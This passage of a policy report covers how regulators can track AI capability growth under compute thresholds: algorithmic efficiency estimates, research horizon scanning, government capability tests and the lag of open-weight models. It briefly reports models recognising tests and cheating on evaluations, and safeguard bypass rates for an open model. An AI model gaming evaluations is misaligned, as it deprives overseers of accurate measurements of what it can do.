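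Next they trained both kinds of network at several sizes, up to 29 million parameters. The Transformer's advantage grew from 7.9× at one level of error to 29× at a more demanding one. Extrapolating to a typical large training run of 2023, at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, they estimated three contributions:

| Change | Gain at 2023 scale |
|---|---|
| From the LSTM to early Transformers | 352× |
| Better balance between model size and amount of data | 3.7× |
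| All the changes that help equally at every scale | 2.6× |

Together these come to about 3,360× between 2012 and 2023, or 2.1× a year. For a run of 10^16 FLOP, the total might be 20×, less than the improvement in hardware over a decade. If future gains also depend on scale, the required compute would fall more slowly as the necessary run gets smaller, and the single-chip dates in the first table would be too early.

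Because the researchers controlled the training runs, they could separate the effect of better methods from that of larger budgets, which is difficult with a database of other people's models. However, their largest figures rest on extrapolating over about five orders of magnitude, so small errors in the slopes change the result a lot. Other sources quote a total of 6,930×, apparently from an earlier version of the same work. The experiments also don't cover reasoning training, better data or anything invented after 2023.

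Every estimate of g depends on which older design is used as the baseline. Many current models use a mixture-of-experts Transformer. As these models grow, their advantage over an LSTM increases by about 63% a year, even if nobody improves the design, while their advantage over an ordinary Transformer stays at about 2×. A regulator who hears that efficiency is rising quickly should therefore ask what the baseline was. A figure measured against a design from 2012 may be a poor guide to how soon someone will reproduce this year's best model with less compute.

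### The cost of running models

Other estimates are based on the price of using a model. *The Price of Progress* (2025) tracks the price of achieving a fixed test score, which fell 5× to 10× a year for leading models. Cheaper hardware and competition between sellers caused part of this fall. When the paper limits the data to open-weight models and divides out hardware improvements, it attributes the remaining fall of about 3× a year to better methods.

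A price estimate can't show how training compute has changed, because a developer can make a model cheaper to run by making it smaller and training it for longer. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites an estimate that using 10 to 100 times more training compute can cut inference compute about tenfold. The model then gets cheaper for users while its training compute rises towards the threshold.

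Tadepalli's October 2026 paper also pools estimates from both sides. His question is whether AI systems could speed up AI research without more chips or people, so he gives half the weight to running costs:

| Estimate in the pool | Weight | Gain a year |
|---|---|---|
| Price of a fixed score on graduate-level science questions | 1/2 | 3.2× |
| Compute for predicting text, 2012–2023 | 1/6 | 2.7× |
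| Compute for recognising images | 1/6 | 2.5× |
| The part of language-model progress that doesn't depend on scale | 1/6 | 1.1× |

He averages the logarithms of these rates and gets 0.92, which corresponds to 2.5× a year. The 95% range is about 1.5× to 7.5×. Without the low last entry, the average would be almost exactly 3×.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed about 4× in 2025, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, so several figures fall close together. The figures measure different things, however, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it appears. Tadepalli's pool has no estimate based on the broad test scores of 2023 to 2025, which produced the higher values. Those scores reflect not only pre-training but also reasoning training and better data, which developers were putting a lot of effort into at the time. The broader measure is more relevant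 to a compute threshold because the law applies to the finished model, but it is also less precise.

### Cheaper access and a higher frontier

If g is 3, a capability that took 10^26 FLOP last year takes about 3.3 × 10^25 this year, so more developers can afford it. A company that still uses 10^26 FLOP gets a model that would have needed 3 × 10^26 with last year's methods. Researchers call that larger figure effective compute. If the company also uses 5× more compute, which is Epoch AI's estimate of the long-run trend, its effective compute rises 15×.

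In practice, better methods have done more to widen access to AI capabilities than to advance the frontier. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds that compute at the frontier grew almost 5,000× over the period studied, while methods shared across the industry made training only 7.5× more efficient. Over the same period, the compute needed for more modest capabilities fell by up to 8,000×, though this figure also includes the effects of individual developers' techniques and the design of particular models.

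Efficiency differed between developers by up to 61× at the same capability. In the extreme case, one company could need 10^25 FLOP where another needs 6 × 10^26, and only the second would cross the American threshold. An industry-wide g is therefore a poor forecast of what the most efficient developer will achieve. Distillation widens the difference between access and frontier, because it helps a developer copy an existing capability with little compute but does little to improve the best models.

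The gain also varies by task. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) used about 7,000 versions of models from 2022 to 2026 to estimate the best score that developers could reach with a given amount of pre-training compute. On four of six benchmarks, limits fitted to older models still described newer ones with an error below 2%, so better methods seem to have done little to raise the best attainable score on those tasks. In mathematical reasoning, the limit kept rising. A regulator who applied a g from mathematics to all of a model's abilities would probably expect too much change, while an average over all tasks could hide a rapid fall in the compute needed for the task that matters.

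### Whether slower compute growth would slow efficiency too

If training runs stopped growing, efficiency gains might also slow, because some improvements give their full benefit only in large runs. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) illustrates this with a deliberately extreme model in which better algorithms raise capability only while there is enough training compute to use them. In this model, if compute stays fixed at T, capability eventually stops rising at T², however good the algorithms become.

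Developers also need compute to find out which ideas work. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Conversely, a laboratory with only small models might have dropped reasoning training, which would probably have been a waste of time on GPT-2. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on compute would make new methods harder to discover and to benefit from.

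However, people clearly can find useful methods on small models and transfer them to larger ones. In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Gundlach looked at contests in which participants try to train a language model to a set standard as quickly as possible. Most of the progress on the medium-sized task came from scaling up innovations from the small one. Even the medium task is small by commercial standards, so this doesn't prove that the same ideas would help in a run of 10^26 FLOP. Small models were also informative in the experiments on Transformers and LSTMs, which revealed a difference in scaling with models of under 30 million parameters, although the researchers already knew which design had won.

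Economists have tried to measure how far extra researchers can make up for missing compute. Tadepalli reports two results from one study by Whitfill and Wu. When they counted all the compute used for research, the elasticity of substitution was 2.58, which means that labour can replace compute fairly easily. When they looked at experiments close to the size of the largest models, it was about zero, so labour couldn't replace compute. Which estimate applies depends on whether a new method must be tested near full scale before anyone can rely on it, and that probably varies by method. Cleaning up training data may need far less testing than a new architecture.

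Compute for experiments can also keep growing when the largest training runs plateau. Leading companies' spending on compute is still growing quickly, and a company that postpones a large run frees chips for smaller ones. Epoch AI notes that capabilities recently improved over a year in which training compute grew little, and thinks better data is the most likely reason. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests that a lasting compute shortage might lead developers to look for methods that make better use of small runs, as university laboratories already do. This would be the worst outcome for a compute threshold, because there would be fewer large runs to detect and more of the capable models would fall below the threshold.

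A regulator should therefore not lower its estimate of g just because the largest runs have stopped growing. An industry-wide chip shortage would be a better reason, though even then the gains from better data might continue.

### What to record

When a regulator records an estimate of g, the entry needs a range, the capability the estimate refers to and the date it was made. "Efficiency improves 3× a year" is missing all three. The table gives these details for the main estimates and converts each range into the time it would take for the compute needed for a capability to fall from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP. The ranges vary in strictness. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues give 95% ranges, as does Tadepalli. MIRI and Epoch AI give 80% intervals based on judgement, and the Rosetta Stone range is the spread across model families.

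| Estimate | Capability | Data or date | g a year | Time from 10^26 to 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | Predicting text | 2012–2023 | 2.7 (1.8–6.3) | 2.3 years (1.2–4 years) |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Combined score on 38 benchmarks | Published December 2025 | 6 (1–50) | 1.3 years (7 months to never) |
| MIRI, author's guess | Average of ten tests | 2023–2025 | 20 (2–200) | 9 months (5 months to 3.3 years) |
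| Epoch AI, author's guess | General capability | Survey of earlier studies | 10 (2–50) | 1 year (7 months to 3.3 years) |
| Tadepalli | Several fixed tasks, half the weight on running costs | Published October 2026 | 2.5 (1.5–7.5) | 2.5 years (1.1–5.5 years) |

The short end of each range matters most for planning. If a regulator needs a year to change a rule, and a credible range includes seven months, the regulator has to start preparing when the first model reaches the capability.

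The date matters because the rate can change. Ho, Denain and colleagues found that the frontier of their capability scores rose almost twice as fast after a break in the trend in April 2024. In simulations, their method could usually detect a doubling of the rate within two to three months, but it raised a false alarm in 38% of the simulations with no acceleration. A regulator could treat such a signal as a reason to re-estimate g, but not as proof that g has changed.

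Writing down a dated range also makes it possible to check the estimate later. In the discussion of MIRI's figures, the commenter who had criticised the method made such a forecast. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp had scored 65.9 on the index in September 2025 after training with an estimated 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP. The commenter predicted that, by 29 September 2026, the lowest training compute for a model scoring 65 would be about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, a reduction of nearly 13×, with an 80% interval from 6 × 10^22 to 10^24. That date has now passed, and a regulator with reliable compute figures for small models could check the result.

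## Scanning research for methods that could change capabilities

Estimates of compute growth and algorithmic efficiency reflect changes only after they reach finished models. A new method starts earlier, as a paper, code or an experiment inside a company. Scanning research means trying, at that early stage, to identify the few methods that will matter.

Governments have long scanned for new technologies in other fields. The OECD's *Building capacity in technology horizon scanning* (2026) draws on 129 exercises run from 2020 to 2025 by organisers ranging from single government units to international initiatives. Australian and New Zealand agencies have shared a scanning service and database since 2004, according to the OECD's *Foresight and anticipatory governance* (2021). A regulator can also scan for itself. Britain's Office for Product Safety and Standards did so in *Horizon Scan 1.0* (2024),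 which includes its method.

Horizon scanning has no standard procedure. Fraunhofer ISI's *Models of Horizon Scanning*, a study for the European Commission, found that no single model suits everyone. The OECD paper reports that organisations have trouble interpreting early signals, and it calls for robust standards and more international collaboration. Most of these exercises also cover far more than an AI regulator needs. The OECD, for example, highlights technologies such as advanced materials, quantum technologies and bioengineering.

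### The scanning cycle

Scanning starts with a written question, which is more useful if it specifies a capability, a compute limit and a deadline. An example is "Which methods could let a model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP match today's best models at exploiting software flaws within two years?" With these details, a reader can tell whether a paper is relevant, and someone can check the answer later. Almost every paper in the field would be relevant to a broader question such as "Which new training methods might matter?"

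Next, the team chooses its sources. Each kind has its own blind spot:

| Source | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Research papers | How a method works and how much it helped | Companies may publish late or never, and many results come from small models |
| Public code | Whether outsiders can run the method | Popularity often follows publicity |
| Benchmark results | A model that scores higher than its compute would suggest | Developers can tune models to well-known tests |
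| Patents | What a company thinks is worth protecting | Most applications stay secret for 18 months |
| Hiring | Where a company is moving its researchers | A new team may achieve nothing |
| Interviews with developers | Unpublished results and doubts | Developers choose what to disclose |

The OECD's *Using foresight to anticipate emerging critical risks* adds forecasts from large groups of people and the use of generative AI to find signals. AI tools can process far more papers than a small team, but a summary of a paper's claims is not evidence that the claims are true.

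The team then collects signals and records the same details for each: the date, claimed gain, task, model size, compute used and baseline. Ten news articles about one paper count as one signal.

Filtering removes methods that are irrelevant to the question or whose advantage disappears in a fair comparison. The advantage often disappears because the new method had used more compute than the old one. The team should keep the rejected entries, because it will need them later to see what it missed.

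Experts then judge what is left. They should write down their own probabilities before they meet, because otherwise the group tends to adopt the most senior person's view. They should also come from different specialisms. In the McGuinness Institute's *Anticipatory governance* (2026), one of the OECD's foresight experts argues that scanning depends on diverse voices, methods and sources. Another warns that conventional scanning often reacts only once a signal has become fairly visible. A regulator could therefore reserve part of the experts' time for methods that few people are discussing.

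The team pays to test the strongest candidates. A laboratory could apply the method to one copy of an existing model, train a second copy in the usual way with the same compute, and compare the two.

The last step is a report to someone who can act on it. *Horizon Scanning in Foresight* (Cuhls, 2019) treats scanning as one part of foresight, the wider work of preparing decisions about the future. Because even a correct alert may otherwise be ignored, a named official should know in advance what a positive result allows them to do, such as question developers or order an evaluation.

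### Why most first alerts will be false

Suppose a team reviews 400 methods in a year, 8 of which will turn out to matter. The team catches 6 of those 8 (75%) and wrongly raises an alert for about 20 of the other 392 (5%). Only 23% of its alerts are right, although it classified about 95% of the methods correctly.

The general formula is

share of alerts that are true = (b × s) / (b × s + (1 − b) × f)

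where b is the share of methods that matter, s is the share of those that the team catches, and f is the false-alarm rate. Here b is only 0.02, so even a low false-alarm rate produces more false alerts than true ones.

A second test that takes few resources changes this considerably. Suppose it confirms 90% of the methods that matter and wrongly passes 10% of those that don't. The table shows the average result over many such years. It also includes a version in which the team loosens its first filter to catch 95% of the important methods, with a false-alarm rate of 20%.

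| Procedure | Second tests needed | True alerts | False alerts | Alerts that are right | Important methods missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict filter only | 0 | 6 | 20 | 23% | 2 |
| Strict filter, then test | 26 | 5.4 | 2 | 73% | 2.6 |
| Loose filter, then test | 86 | 6.8 | 7.8 | 47% | 1.2 |

The strict filter followed by a test gives the most trustworthy alerts but misses the largest number of important methods. The loose version misses fewer than half as many but requires 60 more tests. The loose version is better if the regulator responds to an alert by sending questions to five companies, because a false alert then does little damage. If the response is to impose new duties, the regulator needs the strict version or a third stage.

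These results assume that the second test makes different mistakes from the first. If a laboratory repeats the experiment on the benchmark that misled the team, it might pass half of the false alarms instead of a tenth. The strict version would then leave 5.4 true alerts and about 10 false ones, so only about a third of the alerts would be right.

Small tests can also lead a laboratory to reject a method that works only on large models, as might have happened with reasoning training. A laboratory should therefore use the strongest model it can afford and, if possible, models of several sizes, to see whether the method's advantage grows with model size.

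The number of methods could also rise much faster than the number that matter. With 4,000 methods and the same 8 important ones, the strict filter would give 6 true alerts and 200 false ones. This may happen soon if AI systems start producing a large share of AI research.

### Measuring what models can do

Governments don't have to judge every method from its description. They can also test finished models and look for abrupt changes. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has done this since November 2023. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which came out in December 2025, combines results from more than 30 advanced systems. These are some of its main figures for the best models at each date:

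| Test | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber tasks at apprentice level | Just over 10% success, early 2024 | 50%, 2025 |
| Software tasks that take a person at least an hour | Under 5%, late 2023 | Over 40%, mid-2025 |
| Simplified steps towards self-replication | Under 5%, early 2023 | Over 60%, summer 2025 |
| Open-ended biology questions | Below PhD-level experts, 2022 | Up to 60% above them, 2025 |

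AISI also tested the effect of scaffolds, the software around a model that gives it tools and helps it split up tasks. In late 2024, the best scaffolds raised the average success rate on a public software engineering test by almost 40% compared with a basic scaffold. In AISI's own cyber tests, an improved scaffold matched the earlier one's success with about 13% of the tokens. Scaffolds don't add to a model's training compute, so a scan limited to training methods would miss these gains.

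AISI warns against reading its results as a forecast, and later results support that warning. In the report, it estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete, measured by the time a human expert would need, was doubling about every eight months. In February 2026, it estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months for the period since late 2024. Two newer models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then did much better than either trend predicted, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May.

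The revision roughly doubles the projection for a year ahead. AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time on cyber tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. If that task length doubles every 8 months, as in the first trend, it will reach about 45 minutes a year later (16 × 2^(12/8)). If it doubles every 4.7 months, as in the second, it will reach about 94 minutes (16 × 2^(12/4.7)).

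The pace of the trend since then is hard to measure because the tests have become too easy. Only six of the tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time. AISI also limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare models over time. Without the limit, success rates are so high that AISI can't calculate a task length. The 4.7-month estimate for the earlier trend is more robust, because leaving out any single model moves it only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

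Another weakness of testing is that models can behave differently when tested. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) reports that it has become more common for models to recognise a test or exploit loopholes in it. AISI found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations in July 2026. A score may be too high or too low depending on the kind of cheating, and a regulator has to read records of what the model did to find out which.

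As of late October 2026, AISI's blog listed no second edition of the trends report, and AISI has published newer results in separate posts. *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* explains that before the first edition, AISI had shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies. Through its work with the National Cyber Security Centre, which turns such findings into advice for businesses, AISI can also reach people who can act on its results.

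### Reviewing approaches before they work

Testing can only show what existing models do. In April 2026 the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS), part of Britain's Alan Turing Institute, published a review of 15 approaches that could shape later generations. The approaches include new model designs, alternative training methods and new kinds of hardware. Horton (2026) reports in *UK urged to broaden AI strategy beyond scaling race* that CETaS assessed how each might address current limits in performance, reliability, adaptability and originality.

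CETaS expects future gains to come mostly from combinations of approaches, which makes scanning harder. Fifteen approaches form 105 pairs, but 400 methods form almost 80,000, more than any panel can review. It is more manageable to ask which limitation each method would remove, as CETaS did. Experts can then look for methods that remove different obstacles to the same task.

The review also warns that the promise of a new method may be hard to see for a while because developers keep optimising existing systems. A new design may lose a direct comparison only because its rival has had years of engineering work. This is another reason to test at several model sizes. A method that starts behind but catches up as models grow may deserve more attention than one with a small, constant lead.

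CETaS recommends a standing, cross-disciplinary group in the British government to assess AI for national security. The case for a permanent group seems strong, because a one-off review can't follow up on a method that looks weak at first and later improves, and its members won't be there to learn from their mistakes. According to *CETaS Outlook* (Stockwell, Lloyd and Janjeva, 2026), CETaS already meets government and industry partners every quarter to discuss technology trends. *After Mythos*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, proposes a set of measurable indicators to warn US officials when AI capabilities approach levels of national security concern. A standing group would need something similar, because otherwise its alerts would depend on which members were present.

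The *International AI Safety Report* is more useful for checking a scanning team's assumptions than for raising alerts. More than 100 experts contributed to the 2026 edition, which summarises the evidence and makes no specific policy recommendations. It describes a slowdown, steady progress and a dramatic acceleration as all plausible before 2030. That fairly summarises what experts know, but it doesn't help a regulator decide which method to test next month. The first two editions came out in January 2025 and February 2026, and a method can go from a paper to a widely used product in less time.

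### Forecasts from developers

A scan of published research can't detect a method that a company is using only internally, and developers usually know about their own new methods long before anyone outside does. This delay matters more now that risks have begun to appear earlier, during development, a change that AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) describes.

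The EU has a partial answer in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code that developers can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter applies to models with systemic risk. Under Measure 1.1, each signatory must write a safety framework that includes an estimate of when it will have a model that exceeds the highest "systemic risk tier" any of its models has reached. Each developer defines these tiers of risk in its own framework.

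A change in a company's estimated date may point to a new method, although the date alone won't identify it. If a company moves its estimate from 2029 to 2027 without changing its planned compute, the regulator should ask what else changed. The Commission is also considering industry-wide forecasts, according to Digital Watch's *EU advances GPAI framework with focus on forecasting systemic risks*.

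Combining the forecasts requires judging how much the developers' chances depend on one another. Suppose five developers each see a 20% chance of passing a certain level within a year. If their chances were independent, the probability that at least one would pass it would be 1 − 0.8^5, or 67%. If all five depended on the same breakthrough, it would be only 20%. The true figure is probably in between, since developers hire from one another and read the same papers. The calculation also requires all five forecasts to refer to the same level, but companies can define their tiers differently.

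Developers have some reason to forecast late dates for new capabilities, because an early date invites scrutiny. A regulator can discourage this by keeping every forecast and comparing it with what happened. Each forecast needs to include a probability and a defined level of capability, because a statement like "We do not expect this soon" is too vague to be proved wrong.

### Would a scan have caught reasoning models?

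OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024. Epoch AI's capability index has risen faster since then, at a pace that amounts to about 30 points over the 26 months to November 2026, compared with about 13 at the pace of models without reasoning training. Reasoning training may not explain the whole difference. Ho, Denain and colleagues dated the acceleration in their similar index to April 2024, five months before the release, and developers have put much of their effort into reasoning models since the release. But the new method clearly mattered, and there was no warning of it from the compute threshold.

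Much of the idea was public beforehand. In January 2022 Wei and colleagues at Google showed that a large model solved far more school mathematics problems when the prompt led it to write out its steps. Two months later Zelikman and colleagues published STaR, a method for training a model on its own written solutions that reach the right answer. In 2023 OpenAI published *Let's Verify Step by Step*, about training a second model to grade each step. That July Noam Brown, known for his work on poker-playing AI, announced that he was joining OpenAI to make reasoning methods like these general. Reuters reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had a secret reasoning project called Strawberry. In August Snell and colleagues found that, on some problems, a small model with more time to answer could beat one 14 times as large.

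A team that followed papers, hiring and the press could therefore have put "reinforcement learning on written reasoning" on its list by the summer of 2024. It could not have known how well the method worked on a large model, how OpenAI was training its model, or when a product would appear. Those facts would have justified action. OpenAI said at the launch that it had given the British and American AI safety institutes early access to a research version, so some officials had better evidence than any public scan could have given them. The institutes published their joint evaluation of the full o1 model in December.

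The public evidence was also partly misleading. Many outsiders thought that o1 depended on grading each step or on searching through many possible solutions. In January 2025 the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek published a detailed account of its own reasoning model, R1. DeepSeek found that rewards based largely on whether the final answer was correct were enough to train it, and that its attempts at step-by-step grading and tree search had not worked well. A scanning team might have picked the right general idea but spent its testing budget on step-by-step grading or tree search.

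In an October 2023 foresight paper, the UK government had also made the broader prediction that "New approaches to creating more generally capable systems will emerge." This was correct, but it named no method, capability or date, so nobody could have tested it or based a rule change on it.

Measurements were slower to show the change. In December 2025, AISI was still publishing a doubling time of eight months for cyber tasks. It revised this to 4.7 months about seventeen months after the first reasoning models appeared. Including older models in the average had partly hidden the acceleration, as can also happen with training compute. Even an incomplete warning from research could have prompted AISI to fit a separate trend to newer models sooner.

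This case looks easier in hindsight than it was, because anyone who knows the outcome can pick half a dozen relevant papers out of many thousands. Other ideas attracted just as much excitement at the time, including Mamba, a proposed alternative to the Transformer that appeared in December 2023, and Kolmogorov–Arnold networks, a new way to build neural networks that appeared in April 2024. Neither led to a comparable jump in capabilities. A fair test of research scanning would also have to count the alerts a team would have raised for these ideas.

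One past success is weak evidence that a scanning team is good. A team that catches 75% of important methods is only 1.5 times as likely to catch a given one as a team that catches half. A regulator can learn more by sealing its list of candidate methods every quarter, including those it rejected, and scoring the list two years later.

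## Tracking openly released models

Regulators can't tell from research papers alone whether a method works, but once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download the model and test it. However, dangers discovered after release are harder to deal with in open-weight models than in closed ones. The developer of a closed model can watch for misuse, ban users, improve the safeguards or withdraw the model. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), a developer who publishes the weights permanently gives up these options, because other people can remove the safeguards and run copies on private machines.

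Open-weight models also show what a developer can achieve with a modest amount of compute. Epoch AI estimates that the Chinese company Moonshot AI trained Kimi K2.5 with 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP and DeepSeek trained V4 Pro with 9.7 × 10^24. Both models were among the best open ones when they came out in early 2026. Both totals are below the EU's threshold of 10^25 and far below the 10^26 in the American state laws, though DeepSeek's is only 3% below the EU's, well within the error of such estimates. Regulators in Brussels or Sacramento may also have little influence over a company in China. In addition, the EU AI Act exempts open-source models from some documentation duties unless they pose systemic risk.

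### Measuring the lag

The usual way to compare open and closed models is to fix a capability score, find out when each group first reached it, and subtract:

lag = date of the first open model at that score − date of the first closed model at that score

A variant starts from one open model and looks back for the first closed model that scored at least as well. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used this variant and found that GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, was 3.4 months behind OpenAI's GPT-5.4.

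The next table applies the formula to release dates and scores from Epoch's capabilities index.

| Fixed score | First closed model | First open model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 147 | o3, 16 April 2025 | Kimi K2.5, 27 January 2026 | 9.4 months |
| 148 | GPT-5, 7 August 2025 | Kimi K2.5, 27 January 2026 | 5.7 months |
| 150 | GPT-5, 7 August 2025 | Kimi K2.6, 20 April 2026 | 8.4 months |

Raising the threshold from 147 to 148 cuts the lag by almost four months, because OpenAI's o3 scored 147.3, just enough for the first row, and no closed model reached 148 until GPT-5. Among open models, Z.ai's GLM-5.1 came out two weeks before Kimi K2.6 but just missed the last row with a score of 149.94. The scores aren't nearly precise enough to support such distinctions. Kimi K2.5's interval runs from about 145 to 155, which includes the central scores of both o3 and GPT-5.

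Epoch measured how far open models lagged behind closed ones on each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, then averaged the results. For each day, it took the best open model available and looked for the most recent date when the best closed model was not significantly better. To test significance, it repeatedly resampled the benchmark results and recalculated the scores. If the open model came out ahead in at least 5% of the resamples, Epoch treated it as having caught up. The average lag was four months, compared with three in an earlier study covering January 2023 to October 2025.

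The 5% rule favors open models. If Epoch instead requires the open model's central score to be higher, the lag rises to six months. Open models were also 8 points behind on average, and the index has been rising by about 14 points a year, so closed models would have needed about seven months to gain those 8 points. Six or seven months is probably a better central estimate than four.

Even that may be too short. Epoch notes that open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers tune them more heavily to public ones. Closed developers also don't always release their best models, and the index can't include a model that outsiders haven't tested.

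### What government tests have found

The most detailed public tests of open models come from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the national standards agency NIST. The center has since been renamed, and its NIST page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, describes a mandate that includes evaluating rival countries' systems and the adoption of foreign ones.

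CAISI (2026) ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in cybersecurity, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it could not choose them by their results. It then combined the scores with item response theory, a method from school testing that estimates the ability of each model and the difficulty of each task together:

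p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

Here p is the chance that a model solves a task, θ is the model's ability and δ is the task's difficulty. When θ equals δ, the model succeeds half the time. CAISI converts ability to a scale on which 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten. V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving the same task were about 14 times as high (10^(460/400)). On a task that V4 Pro would solve half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time.

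CAISI concluded that V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which was eight months older. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek had chosen for its own report, V4 Pro looked level with models only two months older. Some of CAISI's results show how much the choice matters:

| Benchmark | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (OTIS-AIME 2025) | 97% | 100% |
| Repairing public software (SWE-Bench Verified) | 74% | 81% |
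| Translating programs between languages (PortBench, not public) | 44% | 78% |
| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2, semi-private) | 46% | 79% |
| Hacking challenges (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 32% | 71% |

The mathematics test can't show much of a gap because both models get nearly full marks. On the software tests, V4 Pro trailed by 7 points on SWE-Bench Verified, which is public, and by 34 on the one that developers couldn't have seen. The tasks also differ, so tuning to public tests may not explain all of this, but a regulator who had looked only at SWE-Bench Verified would have badly underestimated the gap.

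For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI downloaded the weights and ran the model on its own servers. It first reproduced two of Z.ai's published results to check its setup, because mathematics scores were 5–10% lower without a prompt that Z.ai recommends. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from six months earlier overall and one from four months earlier in cybersecurity. The model refused most openly malicious requests but none of ten tasks that involved developing exploits (programs that take advantage of a software flaw).

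AISI reached a similar result for GLM-5.2 with its own tests. On 70 short cyber tasks, the model matched closed models from four months earlier. In a simulated attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a model nearly seven months older. AISI gives less weight to simulations because it has few of them, but the difference suggests that open models may be further behind on long tasks than on short ones.

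This agreement between the two institutes is useful because CAISI has a political stake in the comparison. When NIST published CAISI's first evaluation of DeepSeek in 2025, it quoted the commerce secretary as saying the report showed "American AI dominates". AISI doesn't have the same reason to make Chinese models look weak.

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint report by the two institutes, came out on 23 July, before the model's weights were public. Moonshot had made the model available online on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. In a simulated network attack, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts, but the network had no active defenders, so this doesn't show that Kimi K3 could break into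 a well-protected company. In a separate test on 41 real software flaws, it never managed to run arbitrary code, which the best models did for 20 flaws on average.

Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, came out in August. Japan's AI Safety Institute found it more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing exploits, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, likened the model to their company's Claude Mythos Preview from April and got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64–100% of simulated attempts. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives a lower, independent estimate, putting GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models of early 2026, before Mythos Preview appeared.

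The main estimates from 2026 are:

| Estimate | Open model | Capability | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May | Best available each day, January to May | General index | 4 months (6 under the stricter test) |
| CAISI, May | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Five domains | About 8 months |
| CAISI, July | GLM-5.2 | General | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July | GLM-5.2 | Cybersecurity | About 4 months |
| AISI, July | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Cybersecurity | 4–7 months |
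| Barry, October | GLM-5.3 | Cybersecurity | 6–7 months |

These figures don't show a clear trend, because the tests and models differ. In AISI's own series, which is more consistent, the cyber lag fell from 6–10 months for most of 2025 to 4–7 months. AISI warns that this doesn't predict how quickly open models will match the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

### Distillation

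Open developers can catch up quickly partly because they can learn from closed models. In distillation, a developer sends many questions to a stronger model, the "teacher", and collects its answers. The developer discards the poor answers and trains its own model, the "student", on the rest. An ordinary paid account may be enough, because distillation doesn't require the teacher's weights. However, OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' outputs to build competitors.

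The EU's count leaves out the compute used to train the teacher, which can be far more than the student's whole total. Suppose a company trained a teacher with 10^26 FLOP, and the teacher uses 200 billion parameters for each token. Producing an answer takes about two operations per parameter for each token, so 100 billion tokens of answers need:

2 × (2 × 10^11) × 10^11 = 4 × 10^22 FLOP

If the student has 30 billion parameters and trains on 20 trillion tokens, its own training takes 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP. The provider adds the 4 × 10^22 FLOP and gets 3.64 × 10^24, about a third of the EU threshold. The guidelines allow the provider to leave out the 4 × 10^22 if the data is public, but this would barely change the total.

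If regulators counted the teacher's training in full, a student that had learned from a few thousand of the teacher's outputs would be assigned all 10^26 FLOP, and so would every other student. The EU's choice is reasonable as accounting, but it means a regulator should ask separately which models produced the training data and how much they produced. The answer may be rough, since a developer who buys outputs from a closed model usually doesn't know how many parameters that model has.

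In September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Reuters's *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) quotes an unnamed American official who said Washington sees distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. But two people familiar with the Chinese developers told Reuters it was one factor among several, and Chinese officials reportedly defended it as a standard technique.

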